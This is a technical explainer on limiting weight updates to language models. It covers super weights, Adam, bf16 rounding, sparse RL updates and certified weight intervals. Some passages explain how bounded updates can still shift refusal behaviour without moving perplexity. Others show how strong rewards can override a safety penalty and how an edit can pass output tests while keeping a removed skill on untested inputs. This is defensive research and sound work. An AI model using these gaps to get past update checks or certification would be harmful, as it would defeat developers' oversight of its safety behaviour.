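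Better proofs may not be enough, because some networks really are that sensitive. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, constructed networks whose sensitivity to their weights grows exponentially with depth, even though no weight matrix can lengthen a vector. Their proof compares two nearly identical versions of the first layer. One version removes a direction in the data, and the other keeps a faint trace of it. Each later normalisation step strengthens the trace, until the two networks' outputs are far apart.

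The proof uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature across a batch of examples. Models such as Llama use RMSNorm, which rescales each token's vector separately, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to them. The networks in the proof were also built to be sensitive, not trained on data. In a related experiment on changes to the input, the distance between constructed pairs of inputs grew exponentially with depth, but the distance between random nearby pairs stayed almost constant. The theorem therefore shows that a network can be extremely sensitive despite limits on individual layers, but not that such sensitivity is common.

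Exponential growth isn't inevitable either. Wong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness*, studied residual networks that multiply each block's output by 1/K, where K is the number of blocks. If an ordinary block can enlarge a change by a factor of 1 + C, the scaled version can enlarge it by only 1 + C/K. Over the whole network, the factor is at most

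(1 + C/K)^K ≤ e^C

which doesn't grow with depth. With C = 1 and 64 blocks, the factor is 2.7 instead of 2⁶⁴. Wong and colleagues prove that both the first-order and the second-order effects of a weight change then have limits that don't depend on depth. In their experiments on small GPT-2 models, the best learning rate for the Muon optimiser was the same from 2 layers to 128, which is indirect evidence that the models' real sensitivity also stayed stable.

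With a uniform bound, this result is hard to apply to an existing language model. Llama-style models add each block's output without scaling it down. Even with scaling, e^C is enormous if individual blocks can amplify changes strongly. At C = 50, it is about 5 × 10²¹.

The theorem also depends on an update's effect on whole matrices, which a limit of ε on each entry controls poorly. Suppose every entry of a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix changes by 0.001, either up or down. The change can turn a vector of length 1 into one of length 6.7 if the signs follow a coordinated pattern, but one of length at most about 0.17 if the signs are random.

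Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute their boxes with interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest values each intermediate number could take. Like the layer-by-layer product, it does not account for the fact that two numbers may depend on the same weight, and its ranges become looser than necessary as networks get deeper and wider. Since a change in an early layer passes through more of these steps, the method tends to give early weights much narrower limits than late ones, and in a deep network the early layers can end up almost frozen.

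Their experiments with language models avoid this problem by leaving the model unchanged. The team fed the model's fixed outputs into a single linear layer and certified only that layer. The results show that useful certificates are possible for a small component on top of a large model, but not yet for updates to the whole model.

A developer can avoid the looseness by using the gradient at the reference model, which accounts for all the later layers. One backward pass gives every gᵢ for a chosen set of prompts, from which the developer can compute ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|. But this is only an estimate, because the gradient can change inside the box. Collapse can begin abruptly after several weights have changed together, and the gradient at the reference model may not predict it.

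### Preventing collapse is not the same as preserving behaviour

Even if a limit on every parameter guaranteed that a model would stay fluent, its other behavior could still change. Let L be the loss on ordinary text, and let R be the log-probability of refusing a certain dangerous request minus the log-probability of complying with it. If each parameter θᵢ can change by at most ε, the largest first-order change is ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂θᵢ| in L and ε · Σᵢ |∂R/∂θᵢ| in R. The weights that contribute most to the two sums may be different.

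The two quantities can also respond differently to a tighter limit. Training pushes the gradient of the loss L towards zero, so near a minimum a small update affects L mainly through the second-order term, which shrinks with ε². There is no general reason for training to make the gradient of R zero as well, so R can still have a first-order term, which shrinks only with ε. Suppose, for illustration, that the absolute values of the entries add up to 100 in the gradient of R and 10,000 in the Hessian of L.

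| ε | Largest change in R | Largest change in L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

Making the limit ten times tighter makes the possible change in refusals ten times smaller, but the change in loss a hundred times smaller. Under a tight limit, refusals may therefore still change measurably while perplexity barely moves.

Subramanian and colleagues showed that a model's performance can change while its super weights stay the same. They trained OLMo-1B with LoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix instead of training its entries separately. They applied it only to the attention blocks, so the down-projection weights, which include the super weights, didn't change. Accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from about 61% to 67%. This improvement was intended, but an unwanted change could also leave the super weights untouched.

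Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning weakened models' safety training even though the users had no harmful intent. Their method can in principle certify any property that a developer can express as a suitable score, but their experiments certified only accuracy on earlier tasks, such as recognising hate speech. Models within a box certified this way could still differ in how often they refuse dangerous requests, because the proof covers only accuracy.

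## Do ordinary training updates reach the sensitive weights?

The worst update that a uniform bound allows moves every weight by the full ε in its most harmful direction. Training follows the gradient of a loss or reward rather than searching for that update. It usually uses the Adam optimiser, which already limits each weight's steps to roughly the same maximum size.

### How far Adam moves a weight

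Adam changes a weight by about η · m / √v, where η is the learning rate and m and v are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient. Dividing by √v cancels the gradient's scale, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about η however large that gradient is.

Adam's updates depend on how the gradient varies over time. With PyTorch's default settings, each new gradient contributes 10% of m and 0.1% of v.

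| Gradient over many steps | Size of Adam's step |
|---|---|
| Always the same | η |
| Alternates between 1 and −1 | 0.05η |
| Zero for a long time, then 1 | 3.2η |
| Grows by 11% at every step | 7.3η |

The last row is the worst case. If β₁ and β₂ are the shares of the old averages that Adam keeps at each step, no step can exceed η times

(1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

according to Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*. This comes to 7.3 for PyTorch's defaults (0.9 and 0.999) but only 1.165 when β₂ is 0.95, another common choice. Most real steps are much smaller than η, because gradients from different batches of data partly cancel. (The widely used version AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which these figures leave out.)

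Ordinary training therefore limits how far each weight can move in one step to roughly the same amount. It doesn't limit the total distance, which can grow to about η times the number of steps if a weight keeps moving in the same direction.

### Training only selected weights

Subramanian and colleagues show that the outcome of training can depend heavily on which weights are updated. OLMo-1B collapsed when they trained only its "super weights". They also ran two controls that trained its down-projections in other ways.

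| What the team trained in OLMo-1B | Trained parameters | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| Selected "super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
| Selected "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Selected weights and adjacent entries | About 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random down-projection weights | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

OLMo-7B also fell from 73.3% to about 26% when the team trained only the selected weights. The team added the adjacent entries to let each selected weight adjust together with its surroundings. But the order of rows and columns in a down-projection is arbitrary, so two adjacent entries needn't have any special connection.

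The stated settings give an estimate of how far each weight could move. The team trained on 2,251 questions three times in batches of 16, which makes about 420 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight that took a full step in the same direction every time would move about 0.042. The selected weights moved by about 0.017 on average, or 8% of their size.

The 4,096 random weights could move as far as the 4,096 selected ones, yet the model improved in one case and collapsed in the other. A uniform bound of 0.042 on the change to each weight would have allowed both updates. An auditor who looked only at the largest change to any weight might not have been able to tell the two updates apart.

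The contrast is even greater relative to the weights' sizes. A change of 0.042 is 5% of OLMo-1B's largest weight, but about 12 times the typical size of the weights around the selected ones. Many of the random weights could have changed by several times their own value without breaking the model, but the paper doesn't report how far they moved.

Both controls used one random seed and only the smaller model. The paper's other results suggest that small differences in accuracy are unreliable. LoRA on the attention blocks scored 66.9% in the main comparison but averaged 62.9% over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.45 points, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The 3.5-point gain from training random weights may therefore not be real, but the 38-point difference between random and selected weights is much too large to dismiss.

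It is less clear which weights the team selected. The methods section describes ranking all the model's weights by size, but according to the limitations section, the training experiments used the coordinates that Yu and colleagues found from activation spikes. Those coordinates can't account for most of the selected weights, because Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B and even the smallest experiment trained 100 weights. The team's own spike search found only 58 positions, also too few.

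Size must therefore have determined most of the selection, which also weakens the random-weight control. All the random weights were in down-projections, but by the team's count only 52 of the model's 100 largest weights are, so the two groups may have differed in location as well as size.

The experiment shows that training only large weights can wreck a model, but it doesn't show that the two known super weights were responsible. Training the other 98 while keeping those two fixed would help settle this.

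### Does Adam protect sensitive weights?

Subramanian and colleagues argue that adaptive optimisers automatically make smaller updates to super weights, and that freezing them is therefore unnecessary. Their proof is for an optimiser that divides each gradient by the curvature. A weight whose input is M times the typical size has M times the gradient but M² times the curvature, so this optimiser moves it only 1/M as far as a typical weight.

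Adam divides each update by √v, which grows in proportion to the gradient, so a weight with a gradient M times larger gets an update of the same size (M/M = 1). The paper concedes that Adam's updates are closer to equal, but argues that the steeper loss will still limit how far the weight moves.

The team's own measurements count against strong protection. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, M averaged 5 to 10 in most layers and about 50 in the most extreme. Even a fivefold reduction would have limited the selected weights in OLMo-1B to moving about 0.008 over the whole run, but on average they moved twice that far. AdamW itself made these changes, although the paper calls direct training an externally imposed perturbation that overrides the protection.

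Subramanian and colleagues also cite an average change of only 0.15% under LoRA. This figure comes from the attention matrices, at the same row and column numbers as the selected down-projection weights. That version of LoRA didn't train the down-projections, so the figure isn't evidence that an optimiser kept changes to the selected weights small.

Adam provides a weaker form of protection. If a weight overshoots the bottom of a steep valley in the loss, its gradient changes sign. Successive gradients then cancel in m, and the steps shrink, as in the second row of the table of gradient patterns. But this only works for the loss that Adam is minimising. When the team trained only the selected weights, the training loss fell while perplexity on other text rose sharply, so the training signal contained nothing that would make Adam reverse the updates.

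The same could happen with online updates. If the reward keeps improving as a sensitive weight moves, Adam will keep moving it, even if the model is getting worse at something the reward doesn't measure.

### Sensitive positions after fine-tuning

Developers rarely train only a few large weights. The sensitive positions seem to stay sensitive after ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates before and after instruction tuning in two models. Qin and colleagues ran a similar test on critical neurons. They found three in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 72B and seven in that of Llama 3.3 70B, then masked the same positions in related models without instruction tuning.

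| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 3 | 6.48 | 22,315 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 3 | 5.50 | 51,351 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 7 | 5.54 | 3,850,230 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 7 | 4.25 | 21,410,523 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 7 | 4.35 | 33,289,073 |

Qin and colleagues say that critical neurons also persist through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. Instruction tuning often includes some reinforcement learning, but no pair of models in this comparison isolates its effect.

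Heavier fine-tuning may change which neurons are critical. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the outputs of its R1 model, and the same search found three critical neurons in the resulting model instead of seven. The paper doesn't report whether those three were among the original seven.

A position can remain sensitive even if its weight changes. Llama-7B still worked when Yu and colleagues halved its super weight, so fine-tuning could change such a weight a lot without making it less critical. Neither study reports how much fine-tuning changed the weights themselves, although subtracting each weight's original value from its fine-tuned value would show this.

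### How rounding hides small updates

The number format also affects which weights an update can change. Most developers store language models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's size, so it is much wider for large weights than for small ones.

| Weight | Gap to the next bf16 value | Largest change that may round away |
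|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.83 | 0.0039 | 0.002 |
| 1.9 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |

A training step of 0.0001 will change a bf16 weight near 0.01, but a weight near 0.83 will round back to its old value. If the optimiser writes its updates directly into bf16, this repeats at every later step and the larger weight never moves.

Many training programs avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights and rounding only the version the model computes with. Suppose a weight starts at the bf16 value 0.8281 and increases by 0.0001 per step. The 32-bit copy changes at every step, while the rounded weight stays the same for 19 steps. At the twentieth step, the copy passes the midpoint between two bf16 values, and the rounded weight jumps by 0.0039.

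Omitting the 32-bit copy can seriously impair training. Singh examined 12 open codebases for fine-tuning models that control robots and found that 9 had a default or documented recipe without the copy. In Singh's own runs without it, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights at every step checked. For the SmolVLA model, adding the copy raised the success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 59.3% to 69.5% at the default learning rate, and from 4.3% to 49.3% at a tenth of that learning rate. The training loss still fell without the copy, so the problem was hard to detect from the loss.

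Training in bf16 without a higher-precision copy of the weights can shield large weights from change, because small updates to them are lost to rounding. In the OLMo-1B experiments, the selected weights averaged 0.206, and at that size bf16 would round away a typical step of 0.0001. The weights moved by 8%, so the team must have stored them more precisely during training. With bf16 alone, most of them would probably have stayed where they were, and the model might not have collapsed.

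The bf16 format also affects which changes a uniform bound ε allows. With ε = 0.001, a bf16 weight near 0.83 can't change at all, because the smallest possible change is 0.0039. With ε = 0.01, a weight of −1.9, which appears to be the value of Llama-7B's super weight, can only stay the same or move to the nearest value on either side.

Anyone enforcing such a bound should also check the rounded weights that the deployed model uses. If the 32-bit copy moves from 0.8300 to 0.8301, the rounded weight jumps from 0.8281 to 0.8320, a change 39 times as large that a check on the copy alone would miss.

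### Where reinforcement learning changes weights

Cursor updates its model with reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after this kind of training in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, only 6 to 15% were unchanged.

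The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over almost all the weight matrices. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the team repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed before, they got almost the same model, with every weight within 0.0001 of its value after full training.

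Normalisation layers were an exception and had almost no changes. Rounding may explain this, because their learned scales are often close to 1, where bf16 values are far apart.

Mukherjee and colleagues mainly attribute the pattern to training on text that resembles what the model already writes. When they trained a model on preferences between unfamiliar answers, only 6.8% of its weights stayed the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers left 91.2% unchanged.

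Their method counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this fixed threshold is unreliable. Neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart for weights smaller than about 0.002, so a weight can change and still be counted as unchanged. Using a test equivalent to exact equality, they found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

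The two lowest shares of unchanged weights after reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, came from models with unusually long training. A model that receives updates for months could therefore have most of its weights changed. But the evidence is mixed, because in one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the unchanged share levelled off at around 80%.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning avoids the weights that matter most. They made a low-rank approximation of each matrix and called its largest entries "principal weights", which they used as a proxy for weights with high curvature. Training changed fewer principal weights than chance would predict, and more small weights. They concluded that the structure of the pretrained model steers updates away from sensitive directions.

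Rounding could produce the same overlaps, since a large weight needs a larger update before its bf16 value changes. To show that the model's structure was responsible, the team rotated some of its matrices without altering what the model computed. In the rotated layers, the changed positions no longer matched those from an ordinary run. But rotation also changes which weights are large, so this result doesn't rule out rounding.

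Later studies found that rounding leaves most weights unchanged at individual steps. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. The weights' sizes and Adam's maximum step were enough to predict that 95 to 98% would stay the same.

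*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that, under five kinds of reinforcement learning, each step left 99.3 to 99.4% of the bf16 weights in a 30-billion-parameter model unchanged. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that only 1.27% of the weights with nonzero 32-bit updates in Qwen3-8B changed in bf16.

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the updates look sparser, but point out that the software they used kept optimiser states in 32 bits. Small updates can then accumulate, so rounding individual steps can't fully explain which weights remain unchanged after a long run. Only a weight that keeps moving in the same direction will eventually reach another bf16 value. Comparing the 32-bit copies of the weights before and after training would show whether large weights really move less or only appear to.

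Neither side tested super weights specifically. Zhu and colleagues sometimes classed half of a matrix's weights as principal, so a finding about that group is weak evidence about one or two extreme weights within it.

The learning rate gives a rough idea of how far reinforcement learning could move a super weight. Miahi and Belilovsky trained for 400 steps, so a weight that moved by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step would move 0.0012 in total. That is too little to change a bf16 weight near 0.83 or 1.9. Even if every step were 7.3 times the learning rate, the total would be less than 0.009.

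A uniform bound of 0.01 would therefore have had no effect on these runs, although they were long enough for training on mathematical problems to converge. Developers use this kind of training because it changes how a model behaves. An online update of similar size could also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, even with every weight within the bound and the deployed values of the super weights unchanged.

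## What kinds of limit take uneven sensitivity into account?

A uniform bound gives every weight the same room, although some weights affect the output thousands of times more than others. The alternatives either give some weights more room or limit something other than individual weights. Two weights are enough to compare them:

y = 500·w₁ + 0.1·w₂

Suppose w₁ is an outlier with a value of 2, w₂ is an ordinary weight with a value of 0.02, and an update may change y by at most 1. Suppose also that y changes by 500 per unit change in w₁ and by 0.1 per unit change in w₂. If both weights can move by up to ε, y can change by up to 500.1ε, so ε must be about 0.002. Nearly all of the allowed change in y then comes from w₁, and w₂ can change y by only 0.0002. If each weight can instead change y by up to 0.5, w₁ can move by 0.001, half as far as before, and w₂ can move by 5, which is 2,500 times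 as far.

The table applies each rule to this example. The last column gives the largest possible change in y if another text swaps the two inputs, so that y = 0.1·w₁ + 500·w₂.

| Rule | Most w₁ can move | Most w₂ can move | Largest change in y with inputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit for both | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Allowance split equally | 0.001 | 5 | 2,500 |
| w₁ frozen | 0 | 10 | 5,000 |
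| Proportional to size | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| Weighted by importance | 0.0014 | 7.1 | 3,500 |
| Norm of the whole matrix | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Change in y on the original input | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Unlimited |

Splitting the allowance can stop being an improvement when the inputs change, because the wide limit on w₂ is safe only if that weight's input stays small on every text. No number of test prompts can prove this, since an untested prompt could still produce a large input. A developer could set the limits using the largest input seen across many texts, which would make them safer and also more alike.

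### Freezing the sensitive weights

The simplest way to use a list of sensitive weights is to freeze those weights. Their values then stay fixed, but their effects can still change because their inputs can. If w₁ stays at 2 while a change in an earlier layer moves the input to w₁ from 500 to 505, y changes by 10. Likewise, if Llama-7B's super weight were frozen, changes to the gate-projection and up-projection could still alter the number it multiplies.

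The list may also be incomplete, since weights that are harmless to change one at a time can be critical together. It is not clear that a stable list exists for safety behaviour. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four methods for finding "safety regions", sets of parameters that directly influence safety behaviour. The methods ranged from picking individual weights to picking whole layers, and the team applied them to four model families with ten datasets.

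They measured overlap as the number of parameters in both regions divided by the number in either, so two regions of 100 weights that share 50 would score 0.33. The overlap was low to moderate, and it fell significantly when the team used harmless questions to refine the regions. A developer who froze the region found with one dataset could therefore leave unfrozen many weights that another dataset would have identified.

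### Limits in proportion to size

A proportional limit lets every weight change by the same percentage:

|Δθᵢ| ≤ r · |θᵢ|

If each weight can change only by a set percentage of its own size, and that percentage is below 100%, no weight can reach zero or change sign. Such a limit also has the same effect when a developer rescales part of a model without changing what it computes. For example, a 1% limit allows the same change in output before and after AWQ's rescaling step, whereas a uniform limit becomes stricter for the weights that AWQ enlarges.

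The drawback is that this rule lets outlier weights change the most. Keeping the change in y within 1 in the example requires r to be 0.1%, and w₁ can then move 100 times as far as w₂. At 1%, w₁ could change y by 10. The rule works badly for super weights because they are unusually large and multiply unusually large inputs. The percentage would also have to be small, since OLMo-1B collapsed after its largest weights changed by an average of only 8% during training.

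### Limits weighted by importance

Another rule measures how much each weight matters and restricts the important ones more. Let Fᵢ be the weight's Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's output. The rule is

Σᵢ Fᵢ Δθᵢ² ≤ c

If only weight i moves, the other terms are zero and

|Δθᵢ| ≤ √(c/Fᵢ)

If all n weights use equal shares of the total limit c, each can move by up to √(c/(nFᵢ)), where Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. A weight with 100 times the typical gradient has 10,000 times the typical Fisher information, so it can move only a hundredth as far as a typical weight.

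For the two weights, we can use the squared inputs as Fᵢ, which gives 250,000 and 0.01. The largest possible change in y is then √(2c), so c must be 0.5 to limit it to 1. Either weight can then change alone, w₁ by up to 0.0014 or w₂ by up to 7.1. They can also change together by 0.001 and 5, which are the limits from the equal split.

With n weights, the largest first-order change in the output is √(nc). Seven billion weights moving together can therefore change the output about 84,000 times as much as any one could alone. A uniform bound has the same weakness. The rule also uses importance measured only at the reference model and ignores interactions between weights, so it can miss a critical group.

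Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the soft version of this rule. It aims to stop a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. Instead of forbidding large changes, it adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ Δθᵢ²

Suppose the new task applies a constant gradient of size g to weight i. The weight stops moving when the penalty's opposing gradient, λFᵢΔθᵢ, equals g, so it moves by g/(λFᵢ). This distance grows in proportion to g and has no maximum. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, point out that a strong enough reward can override the penalty and cause any amount of damage to safety.

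### Limits on whole matrices

The spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can lengthen any vector. If the change to a weight matrix has a spectral norm of σ, then for every input x

‖ΔW·x‖ ≤ σ · ‖x‖

This holds however the individual changes combine. In the earlier example, where every entry of a matrix changed by 0.001, the spectral norm of the change was 6.7 with coordinated signs and about 0.17 with random ones. A spectral norm limit of 0.2 would allow the random change and forbid the coordinated one, which a uniform bound can't do. Rotating the model's coordinates doesn't affect the spectral norm.

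But a matrix limit treats all input directions alike, so it doesn't adjust for the difference between an input of 500 and one of 0.1. It also allows the whole change to fall on one weight. Under a limit of 0.2, a single weight could move by 0.2 if no others changed, which is 200 times the 0.001 in the example. A developer worried about super weights would also need to limit changes to individual weights.

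The Muon optimiser makes matrix limits easier to enforce because it keeps the spectral norm of each step at or below the learning rate η, while Adam gives no comparable control. Without weight decay, 100 Muon steps at a learning rate of 0.001 can change a matrix by at most 0.1 in spectral norm.

Newhouse and colleagues used this property to limit the weight matrices rather than their distance from a reference model. With learning rate η and weight-decay coefficient λ, each Muon step multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη and then adds at most η to its spectral norm, so a norm that starts below 1/λ can never rise above it. The team also tested spectral normalisation, which shrinks the whole matrix, and a "soft cap", which mainly shrinks the directions that the matrix stretches most.

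These limits made small models more robust to changes in their input. Two image classifiers were both about 45% accurate on ordinary images, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15 and the other 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound stayed more accurate when the team altered the images to fool it. A three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 also predicted Shakespeare's text better than a published reference model, though the team notes that the reference model may have been poorly tuned. In the team's larger models, achieving a useful bound greatly reduced accuracy, but the small activations suggest that this kind of training might make sensitivity more even across weights to begin with.

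### Limits on the change in output

A developer can limit changes to the model's outputs instead of its weights by running the old and new models on a set of test inputs and rejecting the update if the outputs differ too much. This allows large changes to weights that have little effect on those outputs, but the guarantee covers only the inputs tested.

Suppose an update raises w₁ by 0.01 and lowers w₂ by 50. On the original input, y changes by 5 − 5 = 0, so the update passes. If the second input is 0.2 instead of 0.1, y changes by 5 − 10 = −5.

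Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, proved that this weakness is unavoidable for a broad class of tests. They considered edits meant to remove a skill from a small network, and testers who can see only the network's outputs. Three hidden units are enough to build a function that is zero everywhere except on a narrow interval around c:

β · [ReLU(x − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)]

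ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from zero at c − w to a peak of βw at c, then returns to zero at c + w. A finite set of test inputs always leaves gaps, and the interval can lie inside one of them. So if any network that has lost the skill passes a deterministic test, so does one that still has the skill on some untested inputs. This is true even if each test input depends on the previous answers.

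In one demonstration, the edited network passed tests at 40,401 grid points, but the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide between points 0.002 apart. The problem can also arise unintentionally. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, the team found three edits that passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs but left the skill partly intact.

Random tests can put an upper bound on how common such failures are. The team tried two million random inputs for these edits and never found the surviving skill, so we can be 95% confident that it occupied less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. That may be good enough if failures occur by accident, but it is less reassuring if users search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

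An output test might work better alongside a limit on the weights. A tall, narrow peak in the output needs a steep slope. Small weight changes can't add a very steep slope to a shallow network, but in a deep network many small changes may combine to produce one.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) attached machine-checkable certificates to a related kind of output comparison in models of up to about three billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 3B. The method replaces transformer blocks with simpler approximations and bounds the error. Uddin and colleagues object that such a bound covers a finite set of prompts and measures how far the outputs moved, not how the behaviour changed. A large change in output may leave a dangerous skill intact, while a small one may damage something useful.

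### Calculating limits from a requirement

The remaining approach starts from a stated requirement and calculates how much each weight can change without violating it. Its main tool is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value.

A simple example is a network with two weights, a = 1 and b = 3. The input is 2, the hidden value is h = ReLU(a·2) = 2, and the output is y = b·h = 6. In this example, y must be at least 5, and each weight can change by up to 0.1.

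1. Since a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a·2 lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
2. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so h has the same range.
3. Since b lies between 2.9 and 3.1, y lies between 2.9 × 1.8 = 5.22 and 3.1 × 2.2 = 6.82.

Every network in this box meets the requirement, so the box is a certified region. If each weight can move by 0.2, the lowest output is 2.8 × 1.6 = 4.48, and the certificate fails.

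The largest uniform limit for this network is about 0.129, but the box with the largest area lets a move by 0.087 and b by 0.261. The calculation accounts for sensitivity automatically, since moving a by 0.1 changes y by 0.6 and moving b by 0.1 changes it by only 0.2. It also covers both weights moving at once.

For a classifier, the method compares the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class's score is still higher, every network in the box classifies that example correctly.

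Interval arithmetic does not account for the links between numbers that depend on the same weight, so its ranges can be wider than the true ranges. The certificate remains valid, but the method may reject boxes that are safe.

### InterContiNet

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, used this calculation to train networks on a series of tasks. Their method, InterContiNet, gives every weight a centre and a radius. It trains the centres on the first task as usual, then sets large radii and shrinks them until the worst network in the box is accurate enough. Training on the second task must stay inside this box and produces a smaller one within it. Since every later box lies within all the earlier ones, the guarantees for earlier tasks still hold.

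The developer chooses how much accuracy to guarantee. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task, and the team required it to keep at least 95% of that accuracy, even in the worst case. Later training therefore could not reduce accuracy on that task's training data below about 90.5%.

The team compared InterContiNet with several methods that have no guarantee, including EWC and Learning without Forgetting, which trains the new network to imitate the old network's outputs. The table gives average accuracy after five tasks with two classes each, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The network is given each picture's task in the easier setting and must choose among all ten classes in the harder one.

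| Method | Digits, task known | Digits, ten classes | Photos, task known | Photos, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 15.6% |
| EWC | 97.0% | 18.9% | 67.3% | 11.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 97.0% | 49.4% | 93.0% | 13.9% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 40.7% | 72.6% | 19.1% |
| All tasks trained together | 99.7% | 98.5% | 93.1% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet did better than EWC in all four columns, so a hard limit needn't perform worse than a soft penalty. But imitating the old outputs worked far better on photographs when the task was known, even though that method offers no guarantees. With ten classes, none of the methods came close to the results of training on all the tasks together.

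Actual accuracy can also be far higher than the guarantee. When the team required the network to keep at least 5% of its accuracy on the first task in the worst case, its actual accuracy stayed above 90% throughout, so a weak guarantee doesn't mean that a network will forget the first task.

InterContiNet's guarantees apply only to the training examples. It can't handle batch normalisation, whose statistics may change later, although Wołczyk and colleagues expect normalisation within a single example to be compatible. The box may also shrink to nothing over a long series of tasks. *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that is easier to train because it puts the intervals on the inputs of a second network, which generates the weights. But Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that the successor's guarantee isn't strictly valid, because nothing firmly limits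 updates to the second network.

### Finding the largest safe box

InterContiNet looks for a box that is good enough, whereas Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one they can find. Their algorithm widens the intervals and applies a penalty whenever the worst case violates the requirement. It then checks the finished box separately, so an imperfect search can produce a box that is smaller than it could be, but not a false certificate.

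The team also accounts for having only a sample of the data. For accuracy, the certified minimum must be reduced by

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of held-out examples and β is the accepted probability of error. With 1,000 examples and a 5% chance of error, this subtracts 3.9 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, it subtracts 1.2.

Once the box exists, enforcing it is as simple as enforcing a uniform bound. The developer clips each weight to its own interval, and an auditor checks each weight against the interval's two stored endpoints. In a test on two digit-recognition tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

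The largest box isn't necessarily the most useful. The box kept growing as the search continued, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. The algorithm had been giving most of the room to weights with little influence while nearly freezing the ones that the next task needed. In the two-weight example, w₂ likewise gets a range of ±5 because changing it has so little effect. The team therefore saves several boxes during the search and chooses among them later.

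Its experiments show how restrictive a certificate can be. In the harder digit setting, a network confined to an ordinary certified box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Freezing the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for that task, identified from a sample of its data, raised accuracy to 73%. Frozen weights add no uncertainty to the calculation, so the other weights can vary more. Without data from the second task, the best accuracy was only 39%, achieved by freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task, and results varied widely between runs.

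The team certified a complete network only for handwritten digits, and that network had two small convolutional layers and a final classifier. For photographs, the team kept most of a larger network fixed and certified only the classifier on top.

It took the same approach with language models. Five models, from companies including OpenAI and Alibaba, turned each text into a vector, and a single linear layer used the vector to classify the text as hate speech or not. After training this layer on one dataset, the team certified a box for it and updated the layer on each of five other datasets. A second experiment updated a classifier of English reviews for use in other languages. The certificates guaranteed non-trivial accuracy on the original data, though they sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data.

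### Why early layers can freeze

The formula for one layer shows why, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn, certified boxes can leave the early layers of a deep network almost frozen. Suppose the layer's weights have centres W and radii R, and its inputs have centres z and radii r. Then the radii of its outputs are

|W|·r + R·|z| + R·r

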